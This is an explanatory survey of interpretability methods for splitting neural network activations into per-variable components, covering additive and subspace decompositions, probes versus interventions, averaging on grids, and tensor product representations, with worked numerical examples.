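# Methods for decomposing neural network activations into per-variable components

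## What does it mean to split an activation into one part per variable?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. This list is the layer's activation vector for that input, written h below, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, computes one activation vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model still used as a test case, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Later layers can access the input only through these vectors, so if the output depends on the third word of a sentence, the vectors must contain some information about that word.

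Looking at the numbers in an activation h doesn't reveal which facts about the input it holds, so decomposition methods search for a transformation that splits h into parts, each holding one fact, such as the subject of a sentence or the colour of an object. With a correct split, a researcher could read one fact without the others, or change it and leave the rest alone. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. The methods differ in how they define a "correct" split and what it means for a part to "hold" a fact.

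### Variables and neurons

A variable is a property that can differ between inputs, and its value is what that property is in a particular input. For the list Q M Z, the variable "second letter" has the value M. Representations in trained networks are usually distributed, meaning that each neuron depends on several variables and each variable affects many neurons. Decomposing such a representation therefore takes more than labelling each neuron with a variable. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) compares this to how a computer stores a letter of text as eight bits, none of which is the letter by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "polysemantic" for a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties, and "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables.

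Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network made of such neurons may still have separate parts, because the parts may lie along directions that combine several neurons. They trained recurrent networks (which process an input step by step) on 11 cognitive tasks, then deleted one part of the activation at a time and scored how far this impaired one task while sparing another. In one type of network, dividing the neurons between two unrelated tasks scored 0.00, while rotating the activation vectors and then dividing the new coordinates scored 0.37, a partial separation. In another type, whose neurons had already specialised, the rotation reached 0.73.

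### What the input supplies and what the network works out

Some variables come with the input, and others arise only during the computation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define an input variable as one that depends on no other variable, an output variable as one on which no other depends, and an intermediate variable as any other variable. Their example is a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is true if both w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. The identity of w is an input variable, and whether w equals x is an intermediate variable. A network that solves the task may or may not compute this intermediate variable.

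A part of an activation that stores a relation between two things is easy to confuse with a part that stores the two things themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on the equality task and found a part of its activation that held "w = x". They could not split this part further into the identities of the objects. They then studied a version of BERT, an early language model, adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Part of its activation also seemed to hold a relation, whether one word entails another, as *dog* entails *mammal*. But they could split this part into one piece for each word. It stored the two words, and seemed to hold the relation only because the words determine it.

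### The additive form and the subspace form

Most methods aim at one of two targets. An additive decomposition writes the activation as a sum:

h = b + v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the values of k variables and b is a constant vector. Each vᵢ works like a lookup table, with one vector for every value of variable i. That vector is the component for the variable, and it stays the same whatever values the other variables take. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a two-number illustration: if *dogs* has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* has [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* has [2.6, 1.5]. (Addition ignores order, so the variables must be something like "subject" and "verb" if the sum is to tell who does what.)

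The additive form is a strong condition because changing the third letter from Z to M must shift h by the same vector in every list. A constant and 78 vectors would have to account for the activations of all 17,576 three-letter lists. Trained networks partly meet this condition. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) fitted such sums to the activations of widely used image models, keeping only the directions from which the variables can be read linearly. The sums explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

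The remainder is the part of the activation left over after subtracting the named variables' components, so its size depends on which variables the researcher names. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models sentences about a span of time between two months, A and B, and asked which month falls the same interval after a third month, C. For January, March and May, the answer is July. The interval B − A depends on two inputs jointly, so no sum of separate terms for A, B and C can contain it. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found the interval in the part of the activation that depends on A and B together. That part belongs to the remainder if A, B and C are the only named variables, but much of it becomes a component if the researcher also names the interval as a variable.

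A subspace decomposition changes the coordinates instead:

z = Qh = (z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, r)

Q is an invertible matrix, so Q⁻¹ recovers h exactly from z. Each block zᵢ holds variable i in one or more coordinates, and r is the remainder. Saha and colleagues insist on keeping r because every activation carries information beyond the variables under study, and discarding it would compress the activation as well as split it. Many methods also require Q to be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or a reflection, so that it changes the coordinates of vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

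Each form can be converted into the other under certain conditions. Suppose the additive form holds exactly, and let Vᵢ be the span of the vectors vᵢ(xᵢ), which is everything that scaling and adding them can produce. Suppose also that the spans are linearly independent, meaning that no nonzero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. We can then choose a basis for each span, add vectors to complete a basis for the whole space, and let Q rewrite h in that basis. Block i contains the coordinates of vᵢ(xᵢ), shifted by a constant that comes from b, and depends on no other variable. If the spans are also at right angles to one another, the basis can consist of perpendicular unit vectors, which makes Q orthogonal. Conversely, if every block depends only on its own variable and r is constant, Q⁻¹ turns the blocks into vectors that add up to h.

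Without independence, this fails. Suppose an activation is a single number, with b = 0, v₁ equal to 0 or 1, and v₂ equal to 0 or 2. The activation is the sum of these terms, so the additive form holds, and each combination gives a different number (0, 1, 2 or 3), so no information is missing. But a linear map can only multiply that number by a constant, and any nonzero multiple still depends on both variables, so no subspace decomposition exists. Adding 1 still changes the first variable from its low value to its high one, whatever the value of the second. A method that looks for vectors to add and a method that looks for subspaces can therefore give opposite results on the same activation without either being wrong.

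### A rotation by hand

Two neurons are enough to see a subspace decomposition at work. Let the variables be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let the activation be

h = (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) / √2

Both neurons mix both variables. For x = (3, 1) the activation is about (1.41, 2.83), and neither number is 3 or 1. But h is just the point (x₁, x₂) after a rotation by 45 degrees, so a rotation by 45 degrees the other way recovers it:

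z = ((h₁ + h₂)/√2, (h₂ − h₁)/√2) = (3, 1)

The same activation can be written as the sum x₁(1, 1)/√2 + x₂(−1, 1)/√2. The two vectors are perpendicular, so a rotation is enough to separate the two parts.

An interchange intervention tests such a decomposition by replacing part of the activation for one input, the base, with the corresponding part for another, the source. Let the base be x = (3, 1) and the source x = (5, 2), and suppose we want to change only x₁. Rotating the two activations back gives (3, 1) and (5, 2). Replacing the first coordinate of the base with that of the source gives (5, 1), and rotating forward again gives an activation of about (2.83, 4.24), which is exactly what the input (5, 1) would have produced. Copying the first *neuron* from the source instead gives the wrong activation, (2.12, 2.83). This corresponds to x = (3.5, 0.5), so both variables have changed, and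 neither new value occurs in the base or the source.

In a real network, the remaining layers then run on the altered activation, and the researcher checks the output. Geiger and colleagues do this in the equality network paper with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from an activation rotated by 20 degrees. The base has p false and q true, and the source has both true, so a successful interchange of p should make the answer true. When they copy the first neuron's value from the source to the base, the answer stays false. When they undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate instead, and reapply the rotation, the answer becomes true.

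Interchange accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output implied by the changed variable. For example, if a network reverses lists, the base is Q M Z and the source is A B C, interchanging the third letter should yield C M Q. The score needs a baseline for comparison because guessing earns about 50% on a task with true or false answers, and an interchange in which base and source have the same value for the variable succeeds even if the intervention has no effect. The right Q for a trained network isn't known in advance. Distributed alignment search, the best-known way to find one, learns a rotation by training it to make interchanges succeed.

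### Readable, separable, used

Three claims about a component are often conflated: that the variable's value is readable from the activation; that it is separable, meaning one can change it without disturbing the other values; and that the network uses it, meaning the output depends on it. In the two-neuron example, the first two claims are true of x₁. Whether the third is true depends on layers that the example leaves out. If those layers compute only 10 × x₂, the network never uses x₁, even though x₁ is readable and separable.

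The usual test of readability is a linear probe, a linear classifier (or a linear regression, for numerical variables) that a researcher trains to predict a variable's value from h. If the probe succeeds, a very simple model can extract the information from h. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability*, a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that this is evidence that a system could use the information, but that such decoding can never show that it does. Uselis and colleagues point out that readability also does not imply the additive form. For example, if two yes-or-no variables produce the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), a threshold of 0.5 on each coordinate reads both variables without error, but a sum of components would have put the last point at (1, 1).

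Separability requires more, partly because the direction that reads a variable need not be the direction that changes it. Suppose h = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). A probe for x₁ subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But moving h along (1, −1) also changes x₂, so changing x₁ alone requires moving h along (1, 0). *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) is a benchmark that tests for separability. For example, it takes the component for "continent" from a sentence about Tokyo and inserts it while the model reads about Paris. The model should then answer that Paris is in Asia, but still answer that people there speak French. The benchmark scores these two requirements separately and averages the scores. Whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a location, can do well on the first requirement but cannot meet the second, because it copies the language along with the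 continent.

A probe can read a variable accurately from activations that the network doesn't use to compute its answer, and poorly from activations that it does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts shapes and has one activation vector for each image patch. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the vectors of object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those vectors from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Because the whole vector was copied, the experiment showed that something in it affected the count but could not identify what.

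Neat structure in the activations is no better evidence that the model uses a variable. In the month task, Arora and colleagues found the differences C − B and A − C laid out in the activations about as neatly as the interval B − A. Removing the parts that held these two differences barely affected the model's accuracy, but removing the part for A and B around layer 15 cut it sharply. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. When the researchers removed directions that a probe relied on, many of the removals changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

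Part of the problem is how probes choose their directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that ordinary regression weights each principal direction of the activations by its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a direction along which activations hardly vary can get a very large weight from a small, accidental correlation. In a toy transformer, the resulting probe predicted its target well even on held-out data, but steering along its directions had almost no effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for a person's year of birth and swapped the activations' components along the probe's direction between people. The squared error against the source person's birth decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Penalizing large weights, with the penalty's strength chosen by intervention results, reduced the error to 7.1, and training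 a direction directly on the swaps reduced it to 6.4. Llama-2-7B therefore does use the year of birth at the probed layer, although an experimenter who had tried only the first probe would have concluded that it does not.

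## Can the parts be estimated by averaging?

If an activation is a constant plus one vector per variable, averaging recovers the vectors. This requires a balanced grid of inputs, in which every combination of values occurs equally often. The average of all the activations, or grand mean, is the constant b. The component for a value such as "red" is the average activation of the red inputs minus the grand mean. Each shape is as common among the red inputs as in the whole grid, so the shapes' contributions cancel in the subtraction. Statisticians call these components main effects.

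Consider two colours and two shapes, with these activations:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| **blue** | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

The grand mean is (1, 1.25). The activations for red inputs average (2, 1), so the component for red is (1, −0.25), and for blue it is (−1, 0.25). The components for square and circle are (0, −1.25) and (0, 1.25). For the blue circle, the additive prediction is (1, 1.25) + (−1, 0.25) + (0, 1.25) = (0, 2.75), but the actual activation is (0, 3). The other three predictions are also off by 0.25 in the second number. The squared errors add up to 0.25, and the squared distances of the activations from the grand mean add up to 10.75. The fit therefore explains 1 − 0.25/10.75 of the variance, or about 97.7%.

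No additive fit has a smaller squared error than the one found by averaging. Its errors average to zero over all inputs that share a value, such as the red inputs or the circles. Changing the components shifts each prediction by a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. These shifts are uncorrelated with the errors, so they can only increase the total squared error. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any number of variables, even when some values are more common than others, as long as the variables are statistically independent.

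The sums don't determine the components uniquely, because adding a vector to every colour's component and subtracting it from every shape's component leaves all the sums unchanged. The method above removes this ambiguity by requiring each variable's components to average to zero. As a result, the component for "red" describes how red differs from the average colour in the grid, and it can change if the researcher adds more colours.

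### The four-point test

For two binary variables, the additive form holds exactly when

h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ = 0

where the subscripts are the values of the two variables. Rearranged, this is h₁₁ − h₀₁ = h₁₀ − h₀₀: changing the first variable shifts the activation by the same vector whatever the second variable is. In the example, with 1 standing for blue and for circle, the left side of the test is (0, 3) − (0, 0) − (2, 2) + (2, 0) = (0, 1). This second difference has size 1 because going from square to circle adds 2 to the second number for red shapes but 3 for blue ones. Such a dependence is an interaction between the variables, and it is all that the remainder contains here. The least-squares fit spreads it evenly over the four cells, which is why every prediction is off by a quarter of it. A larger grid is additive if it passes the test for every two values of every two variables,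 with the other variables held fixed.

A high share of explained variance can be misleading on a small grid. Four activations differ from their mean in only three independent ways (colour, shape and interaction), and with random vectors each would account for a third of the variance on average. An additive fit, which leaves out the interaction, would explain about 67% of the variance in pure noise. For the 17,576 three-letter lists, it would explain only 75/17,575, or 0.4%. Explaining half the variance would therefore be strong evidence of additive structure in the lists, but not in the four activations.

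### Uneven grids and noisy averages

Averaging gives wrong estimates when the variables are correlated. Suppose that colour changes only the first number, from 0 for blue to 2 for red, and shape changes only the second, from 0 for square to 2 for circle. The additive form then holds exactly. Suppose also that the sample contains three red squares, one red circle, one blue square and three blue circles. The red inputs average (2, 0.5) and the blue ones (0, 1.5), a difference of (2, −1). The true effect of colour is (2, 0), so the estimate for colour includes part of the effect of shape.

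Regression avoids this by choosing all the vectors jointly to minimise the squared error over the actual sample. Here it recovers (2, 0), since the true vectors leave no error. It can't recover the vectors if the sample contains only red squares and blue circles, because colour and shape then always change together and many splits fit equally well.

Some tasks rule out certain combinations. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three tokens, one for each of three variables. With two values per variable, there are six possible tokens and 36 ordered pairs, but 12 pairs never occur because they would repeat a variable. The average for a given second token therefore leaves out both tokens of its own variable, which biases the average by an amount that depends on that variable.

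Mohammadpour and Franke instead jointly fitted one vector for each first token and one for each second token to the other 24 pairs. With so few pairs, this fit would leave about 57% of the variance unexplained in a table of random values. In the networks' activations after the layer that combines the two tokens, the unexplained share was orders of magnitude smaller. Each token's contribution was also about half as large as its effect when it appeared alone, so the networks were close to averaging the two tokens' effects.

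Even on a balanced grid, each cell is usually an average over a limited number of sentences, and the noise left after averaging looks like interaction. To deal with this, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, randomly split the sentences into two halves, compute the components in each, and measure a component's size by the dot product of its two estimates. This product is large for a real component because it points the same way in both halves, while the noise in the two halves is independent and cancels on average.

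### Other ways to combine the parts

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposes a general measure, tree reconstruction error, which allows parts to be combined in ways other than addition. The researcher specifies how each input breaks down into parts, then chooses a composition function that turns two vectors into one, and a distance between vectors. An optimiser searches for one vector per basic part that brings the composed vectors as close as possible to the network's own. The score is the average distance that remains between them. With addition and squared distance on a balanced grid, the best vectors are the averages described above.

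Other functions can capture structure that addition misses. The sum of four vectors for "green", "square", "blue" and "triangle" is the same whether the square or the triangle is green. For such cases, Andreas used the function Aa + Bb, where a and b are the two parts' vectors and A and B are learned matrices, so that swapping the parts changes the result.

But a composition function that is too flexible makes the score uninformative. Andreas points out that if no two inputs have the same breakdown into parts, the function can be a lookup table that returns the network's vector for each combination, so the error is zero for any network. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, showed that even a small neural network is flexible enough to give random codes a low error. They constructed codes that describe coloured shapes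 with two-symbol messages, including some that assign the messages at random. The random codes scored badly, as they should, when the composition function used learned matrices, but had a low error when it was a two-layer network. One safeguard is to fit the function on some combinations and measure the error on others, since memorising random messages doesn't help predict new ones.

A low error can also mean that there is little to reconstruct. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a speaker that described two objects in a string of characters and a listener that tried to identify them. Speakers with lower reconstruction error had a smaller gap between their results on familiar and new objects (r = 0.50). They also tended to do worse overall (r = 0.57), largely because some used trivial strategies, such as sending the same message every time. A constant message can be reconstructed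 perfectly, but it doesn't get a high share of variance explained, because it has no variance to explain.

### Captions in CLIP

Trager and colleagues applied the averages to CLIP, a pair of networks that give an image and its caption similar vectors. They embedded captions such as "an image of a [adjective] [noun]" for all 28,175 combinations of 115 adjectives and 245 nouns in the MIT-States dataset. They then replaced the caption vectors with sums built from 360 components, one for each adjective and noun, and used both versions to label images. The original vectors gave the right combination for 7.7% of the images, and the sums for 11.5%. Adding CLIP's vector for a caption with only the adjective to its vector for a caption with only the noun gave 10.0%. On a smaller dataset of shoes, the sums were slightly less accurate than the original vectors (10.8% against 12.4%) but more accurate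 than the added single-word caption vectors (8.4%).

Averaging can also remove an unwanted variable. When CLIP classifies hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark, its accuracy differs between men and women. For each hair colour, Trager and colleagues averaged the vectors for the male and female versions of the caption. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

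Some of the additive structure exists before training. On MIT-States, the mean squared distance between the caption vectors and their additive fit was 0.23 in the trained text encoder, compared with 0.78 between pairs of caption vectors. In a randomly initialised encoder, the figures were 0.04 and 0.10. Captions that share a word share part of their input, which can produce a roughly additive pattern even in an untrained network. The words *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* are a better test of the effect of training, because no repeated word marks gender. Their vectors formed a visibly additive pattern in the trained encoder but not in the random one.

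The components also depended on the choice of grid. Trager and colleagues fed text vectors for "green house" to an image generator. A vector built from components averaged over five colours and four objects produced houses that were green. When they instead computed the component for "green" from "house" captions alone, amplifying it made the pictures look more like greenhouses.

The additive form limits what CLIP can express. CLIP scores a caption against an image by the dot product of their vectors, so if the caption vectors pass the four-point test, the scores for "red cube" and "blue sphere" must have the same total as those for "red sphere" and "blue cube" for every image. CLIP then can't score both correct captions above both wrong ones for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. Trager and colleagues prove more generally that the caption vectors are additive exactly when the model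 treats the variables as independent given any image. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues more broadly that no embedding space of CLIP's kind can be ideal, even in a simplified world of objects, attributes and relations. Uselis and colleagues have since found partly additive structure in the image vectors of CLIP and other models.

### Phrases and their parts

Another approach takes the parts' vectors from the network itself. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, split 823,000 English phrases in two by their grammar, so that "green eggs and ham" became "green eggs" and "and ham". They tried to predict a language model's vector for the whole phrase from its vectors for the two parts. A weighted sum plus a constant was usually the best of the rules they compared. The raw similarity scores were very high, up to 0.9997 out of 1, but vectors in these models all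 point in similar directions, so even unrelated phrases score high.

To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided each prediction's distance from the right phrase by its distance from a random one, so a perfect prediction would score 0. For BERT, with each phrase represented by the average of its token vectors, the weighted sum scored 0.21 and copying the right-hand part scored 0.22. The gap was larger for GPT-2 (0.35 against 0.42), but in most of the models the right-hand part alone did almost as well as the weighted sum, perhaps partly because it is often much longer than the left-hand part. A good prediction of the whole phrase is therefore weak evidence that the model has combined both parts.

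The models' scores also correlated only weakly with human judgments. Three people rated how well they could understand each of about 1,000 phrases from its parts, and the correlation between their ratings and the scores was at most 0.19. Using an older type of word vector, Andreas had found a somewhat stronger correlation of −0.34 between reconstruction error and human ratings of noun compounds. *Polo shirt* and *application form* had some of the lowest errors, and *nest egg* and *lip service* some of the highest.

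### What the remainder contains

More recently, Mohammadpour and Franke looked closely at the interactions. They used three variables, a cause and its two effects, each either positive or negative, which gave six tokens. They split the networks' vectors for these tokens into a variable term (which of the three it is), a value term (positive or negative) and an interaction term. The variable term was the largest. The value term was larger where the effects followed the cause more reliably. The interaction term was small but systematic, since nearly all of it lay along a single contrast between how the cause and the effects responded to a change of value.

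Houghton and colleagues made a similar split in six pretrained language models, separating what a word such as *walk* contributes, what being a noun or a verb contributes, and the interaction, which is specific to *walk* as a verb. The interaction was present in every model and grew from layer to layer. Interactions can arise even when nothing about the words is irregular. When the researchers trained small networks on an artificial language that had no interactions, those with a nonlinear layer sometimes developed them. At the widest layer size, the interaction made up a median of 0.6% of the representation, but it was statistically detectable in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. A purely linear network can't develop interactions this way. A common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, applying a ReLU to the additive quantity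 x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which fails the four-point test.

The same arithmetic works on a model's outputs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) splits the log-probability of a correct answer into a term for the fact, a term for the task, and their interaction. Between early training and the post-trained models, the interaction's share of the variance rose from about 0.04 to between 0.21 and 0.23, while the task term's share fell from 0.84 to 0.03. In the post-trained models, differences in the tasks' overall difficulty mattered little, but which facts were easy varied more from task to task.

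With three variables, averaging can separate interactions between pairs from those that involve all three. The AB term, for example, is the average over C, minus the grand mean and the main effects of A and B. The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting the grand mean, main effects and pairwise terms. Arora and colleagues used this split in the month task, where the answer is C + B − A. Around layers 17 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the three-way term became organised by the answer, and removing it from then on sharply reduced accuracy. When they instead kept only that term and the grand mean at the final token, the model did better than with its activations intact. Keeping the grand mean alone gave much lower accuracy, so the model wasn't simply recomputing the answer from other tokens. A purely additive fit to A, B and C would have missed the three-way term, which held the answer.

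## How can a vector record which item stands in which position?

If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would get the same vector, since addition ignores order. The same would happen to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To tell such inputs apart, the network needs a vector that records which item is in which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and usually study it in the brain.

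One solution is to use a separate vector for each combination of word and position, such as "*cats* as subject" and "*cats* as object". These vectors can be added without losing track of which word is in which position, and their sum is an additive decomposition with the variables "subject", "verb" and "object". But Zhang and McCoy (2026) object in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a language model would need far too many such vectors, and that the vectors would not reflect what two uses of the same word have in common.

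### Fillers, roles and their products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, builds the vector for each combination from two reusable parts. A filler is an item, such as *cats*, and a role is the position it occupies, such as subject. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every number in f times every number in r, with one row per number in f and one column per number in r. A tensor product representation (TPR) is the sum of these tables over all the filler-role pairs in the input:

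T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Take two letters, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and two roles, r₁ = (1, 0) for "first" and r₂ = (1, 1) for "second". With a slash between the rows of each table, the two possible orders give:

A B: A ⊗ r₁ + B ⊗ r₂ = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 1 1] = [1 0 / 1 1]

B A: B ⊗ r₁ + A ⊗ r₂ = [0 0 / 1 0] + [1 1 / 0 0] = [1 1 / 1 0]

The first column equals A + B, which is (1, 1) in either order. The second column contains only the second letter's vector, which is (0, 1) for A B and (1, 0) for B A.

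Unbinding recovers the filler of a chosen role. It multiplies the table by an unbinding vector u, which sums the columns weighted by the numbers in u. The unbinding vector for the first role is u₁ = (1, −1), so we subtract the second column from the first. For A B, this gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is A. For the second role, u₂ = (0, 1) selects the second column, which is B. Each unbinding vector has a dot product of 1 with its own role vector and 0 with the other, so the result contains only the chosen role's filler. Smolensky proves that unbinding can be exact whenever the vectors of the occupied roles are linearly independent, which requires each role vector to have at least as many numbers as there are occupied roles.

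A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself in place of u. In the example, multiplying the table for A B by r₁ gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of A and B. The wrong filler, B, appears because the two role vectors point in similar directions. Its weight relative to A's is the cosine of the angle between the role vectors times the ratio of their lengths (here 0.71 × 1.41 = 1). If the role vectors are at right angles, the result contains only the correct filler, though its scale may be wrong.

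In the simplest TPRs, each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each column of the table holds one filler. This is a subspace decomposition with one block per position. Engineers often built networks this way. For example, NETtalk, a 1980s system that learned to pronounce English, had seven groups of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. In Smolensky's more general form, every unit can help represent every position. If the role vectors are linearly independent, unbinding all the roles recovers the separate blocks, so the two forms differ only by a change of coordinates.

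Smolensky first presented the TPR in 1987, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, as a proposal for how a neural network could represent structured objects such as sentences. He developed it partly in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks could not do this adequately. In 1990, Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to develop representations of linguistic structure by themselves.

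### Fitting a TPR to a trained network

Almost thirty years later, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether trained recurrent networks had developed TPRs without anyone designing them to. Their method, which now goes by the name DISCOVER, approximates a network's activation h with a linearly transformed TPR:

ĥ = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

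The matrix W converts the table, written out as one long list, into a vector of the same length as h. It also accounts for any rotation or stretching of the network's coordinates relative to the table's. The vector b is a constant.

In a 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and condenses it into 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from those numbers alone. The analysis has four steps:

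1. Choose a role scheme, a rule that assigns a role to each letter of a list.
2. Give every letter and every role a trainable vector of 20 numbers. Each table then has 400 numbers, which W reduces to 64.
3. Freeze the network and record its activations for 50,000 lists. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the squared error between ĥ and h.
4. For 5,000 other lists, give the decoder ĥ instead of h, without retraining it, and count how often the whole output is correct.

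The last step is demanding because the decoder receives only what the formula computes from the letters and their roles, without the remainder of the original activation. But ĥ only has to match h in the respects that affect the decoder's output. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to six kinds of recurrent network that copied or reversed lists of numbers. On average, the fits explained 94% of the variance in the activations, yet the decoders produced the right list 99.97% of the time.

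A fitted TPR also provides linear probes without further training. Zhang and McCoy undo W as far as possible, unbind a role, and compare the result with each filler vector. All three operations are linear, so together they form a single linear probe. These probes were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones. Both kinds misread some positions in two of the three network types, although the decoders could recover the full list from the fitted TPR. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the nonlinear decoder can use.

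### Which roles?

The researcher has to guess which positions the network distinguishes. McCoy and colleagues compare five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | first | fourth-to-last | (0, 3) | #_M | present |
| M | second | third-to-last | (1, 2) | Q_Z | present |
| Z | third | second-to-last | (2, 1) | M_C | present |
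| C | fourth | last | (3, 0) | Z_# | present |

A letter's bidirectional role is the number of letters to its left and the number to its right. Its Wickelrole is the two letters next to it, with # marking the edge of the list. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it records which letters are present but not their order.

For lists of a fixed length, the first three schemes are equivalent. In a four-letter list, for example, the first letter is always the fourth-to-last. The schemes differ only in which positions they treat as the same across lists of different lengths, so comparing them requires lists of several lengths, as in the reversal experiment. In that experiment, bidirectional roles gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense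 because the output starts with the last letter.

The number of adjustable vectors in each scheme doesn't fully explain these differences. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes both have six roles. The bidirectional scheme has 21 roles and fits better than Wickelroles, which have 729. Wickelroles also can't distinguish some lists, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A, because they contain exactly the same letters in the same contexts.

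Neighbour-based roles can avoid a confusion that positional roles cause. Smolensky considers a vector that has to hold two pairs at once, *ab* and *cd*. With positional roles, the vector is a sum that contains *a* and *c* as first letters and *b* and *d* as second letters, so the pairs *ad* and *cb* would give the same sum. If each letter's role is instead its right-hand neighbour, the sum contains "*a* before *b*" and "*c* before *d*", which differs from the sum for *ad* and *cb*.

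In the 2018 experiments, networks had to reproduce lists of digits, and the best scheme depended on how the network processed its input. For networks that read from left to right, bidirectional roles gave the right output over 99% of the time, left-to-right roles 87% and right-to-left roles 11%. For networks that combined the digits according to a tree, only roles based on positions in the tree gave a good approximation. No scheme worked for networks that read the list in both directions. These reproduced only 83% of the lists correctly even with their own activations, so they may not have had a reliable way of storing order.

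The same method found little structure in four then-current sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. For InferSent, which was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.19 with bag-of-words roles and 0.16 with the best scheme (where 1 is the error of a fit to random vectors). McCoy and colleagues suspected that the usual training tasks did little to require the encoders to store word order. Their 2026 paper supports this explanation. Bag-of-words roles fitted networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, much better than networks trained to reverse or copy their input.

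### An additive form with shared parts

A TPR with positional roles is an additive decomposition in which the positions share their letter vectors. To see this, suppose that a role vector has two numbers, r = (s, t). The columns of f ⊗ r are then sf and tf. If W₁ is the part of W that multiplies the first column and W₂ the part that multiplies the second, then

W(f ⊗ r) = sW₁f + tW₂f = Mᵣf, where Mᵣ = sW₁ + tW₂

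So each role acts as a matrix that transforms the filler's vector. In the example above, the matrix for the first position is W₁ and the matrix for the second is W₁ + W₂. For lists of k letters, the whole approximation is

ĥ = b + M₁f(x₁) + M₂f(x₂) + … + Mₖf(xₖ)

This is the additive form with vᵢ(xᵢ) = Mᵢf(xᵢ). An ordinary additive decomposition has an unrelated table of vectors for each position, whereas here all positions share one table, f, and each transforms it in its own way. Andreas's composition function Aa + Bb has the same form, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call additive matrix binding. With Wickelroles, the sum is not additive in the individual letters, because each term depends on three neighbouring letters.

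The shared table lets us predict components for combinations absent from the data used for fitting, which an ordinary additive decomposition does not allow. Suppose the letter vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), so that C = A + B. Multiplying by a matrix preserves this relation, so in every position the component for C must be the sum of the components for A and B. We can therefore calculate the component for C in third position from those for A and B, even if no list in the data had C there.

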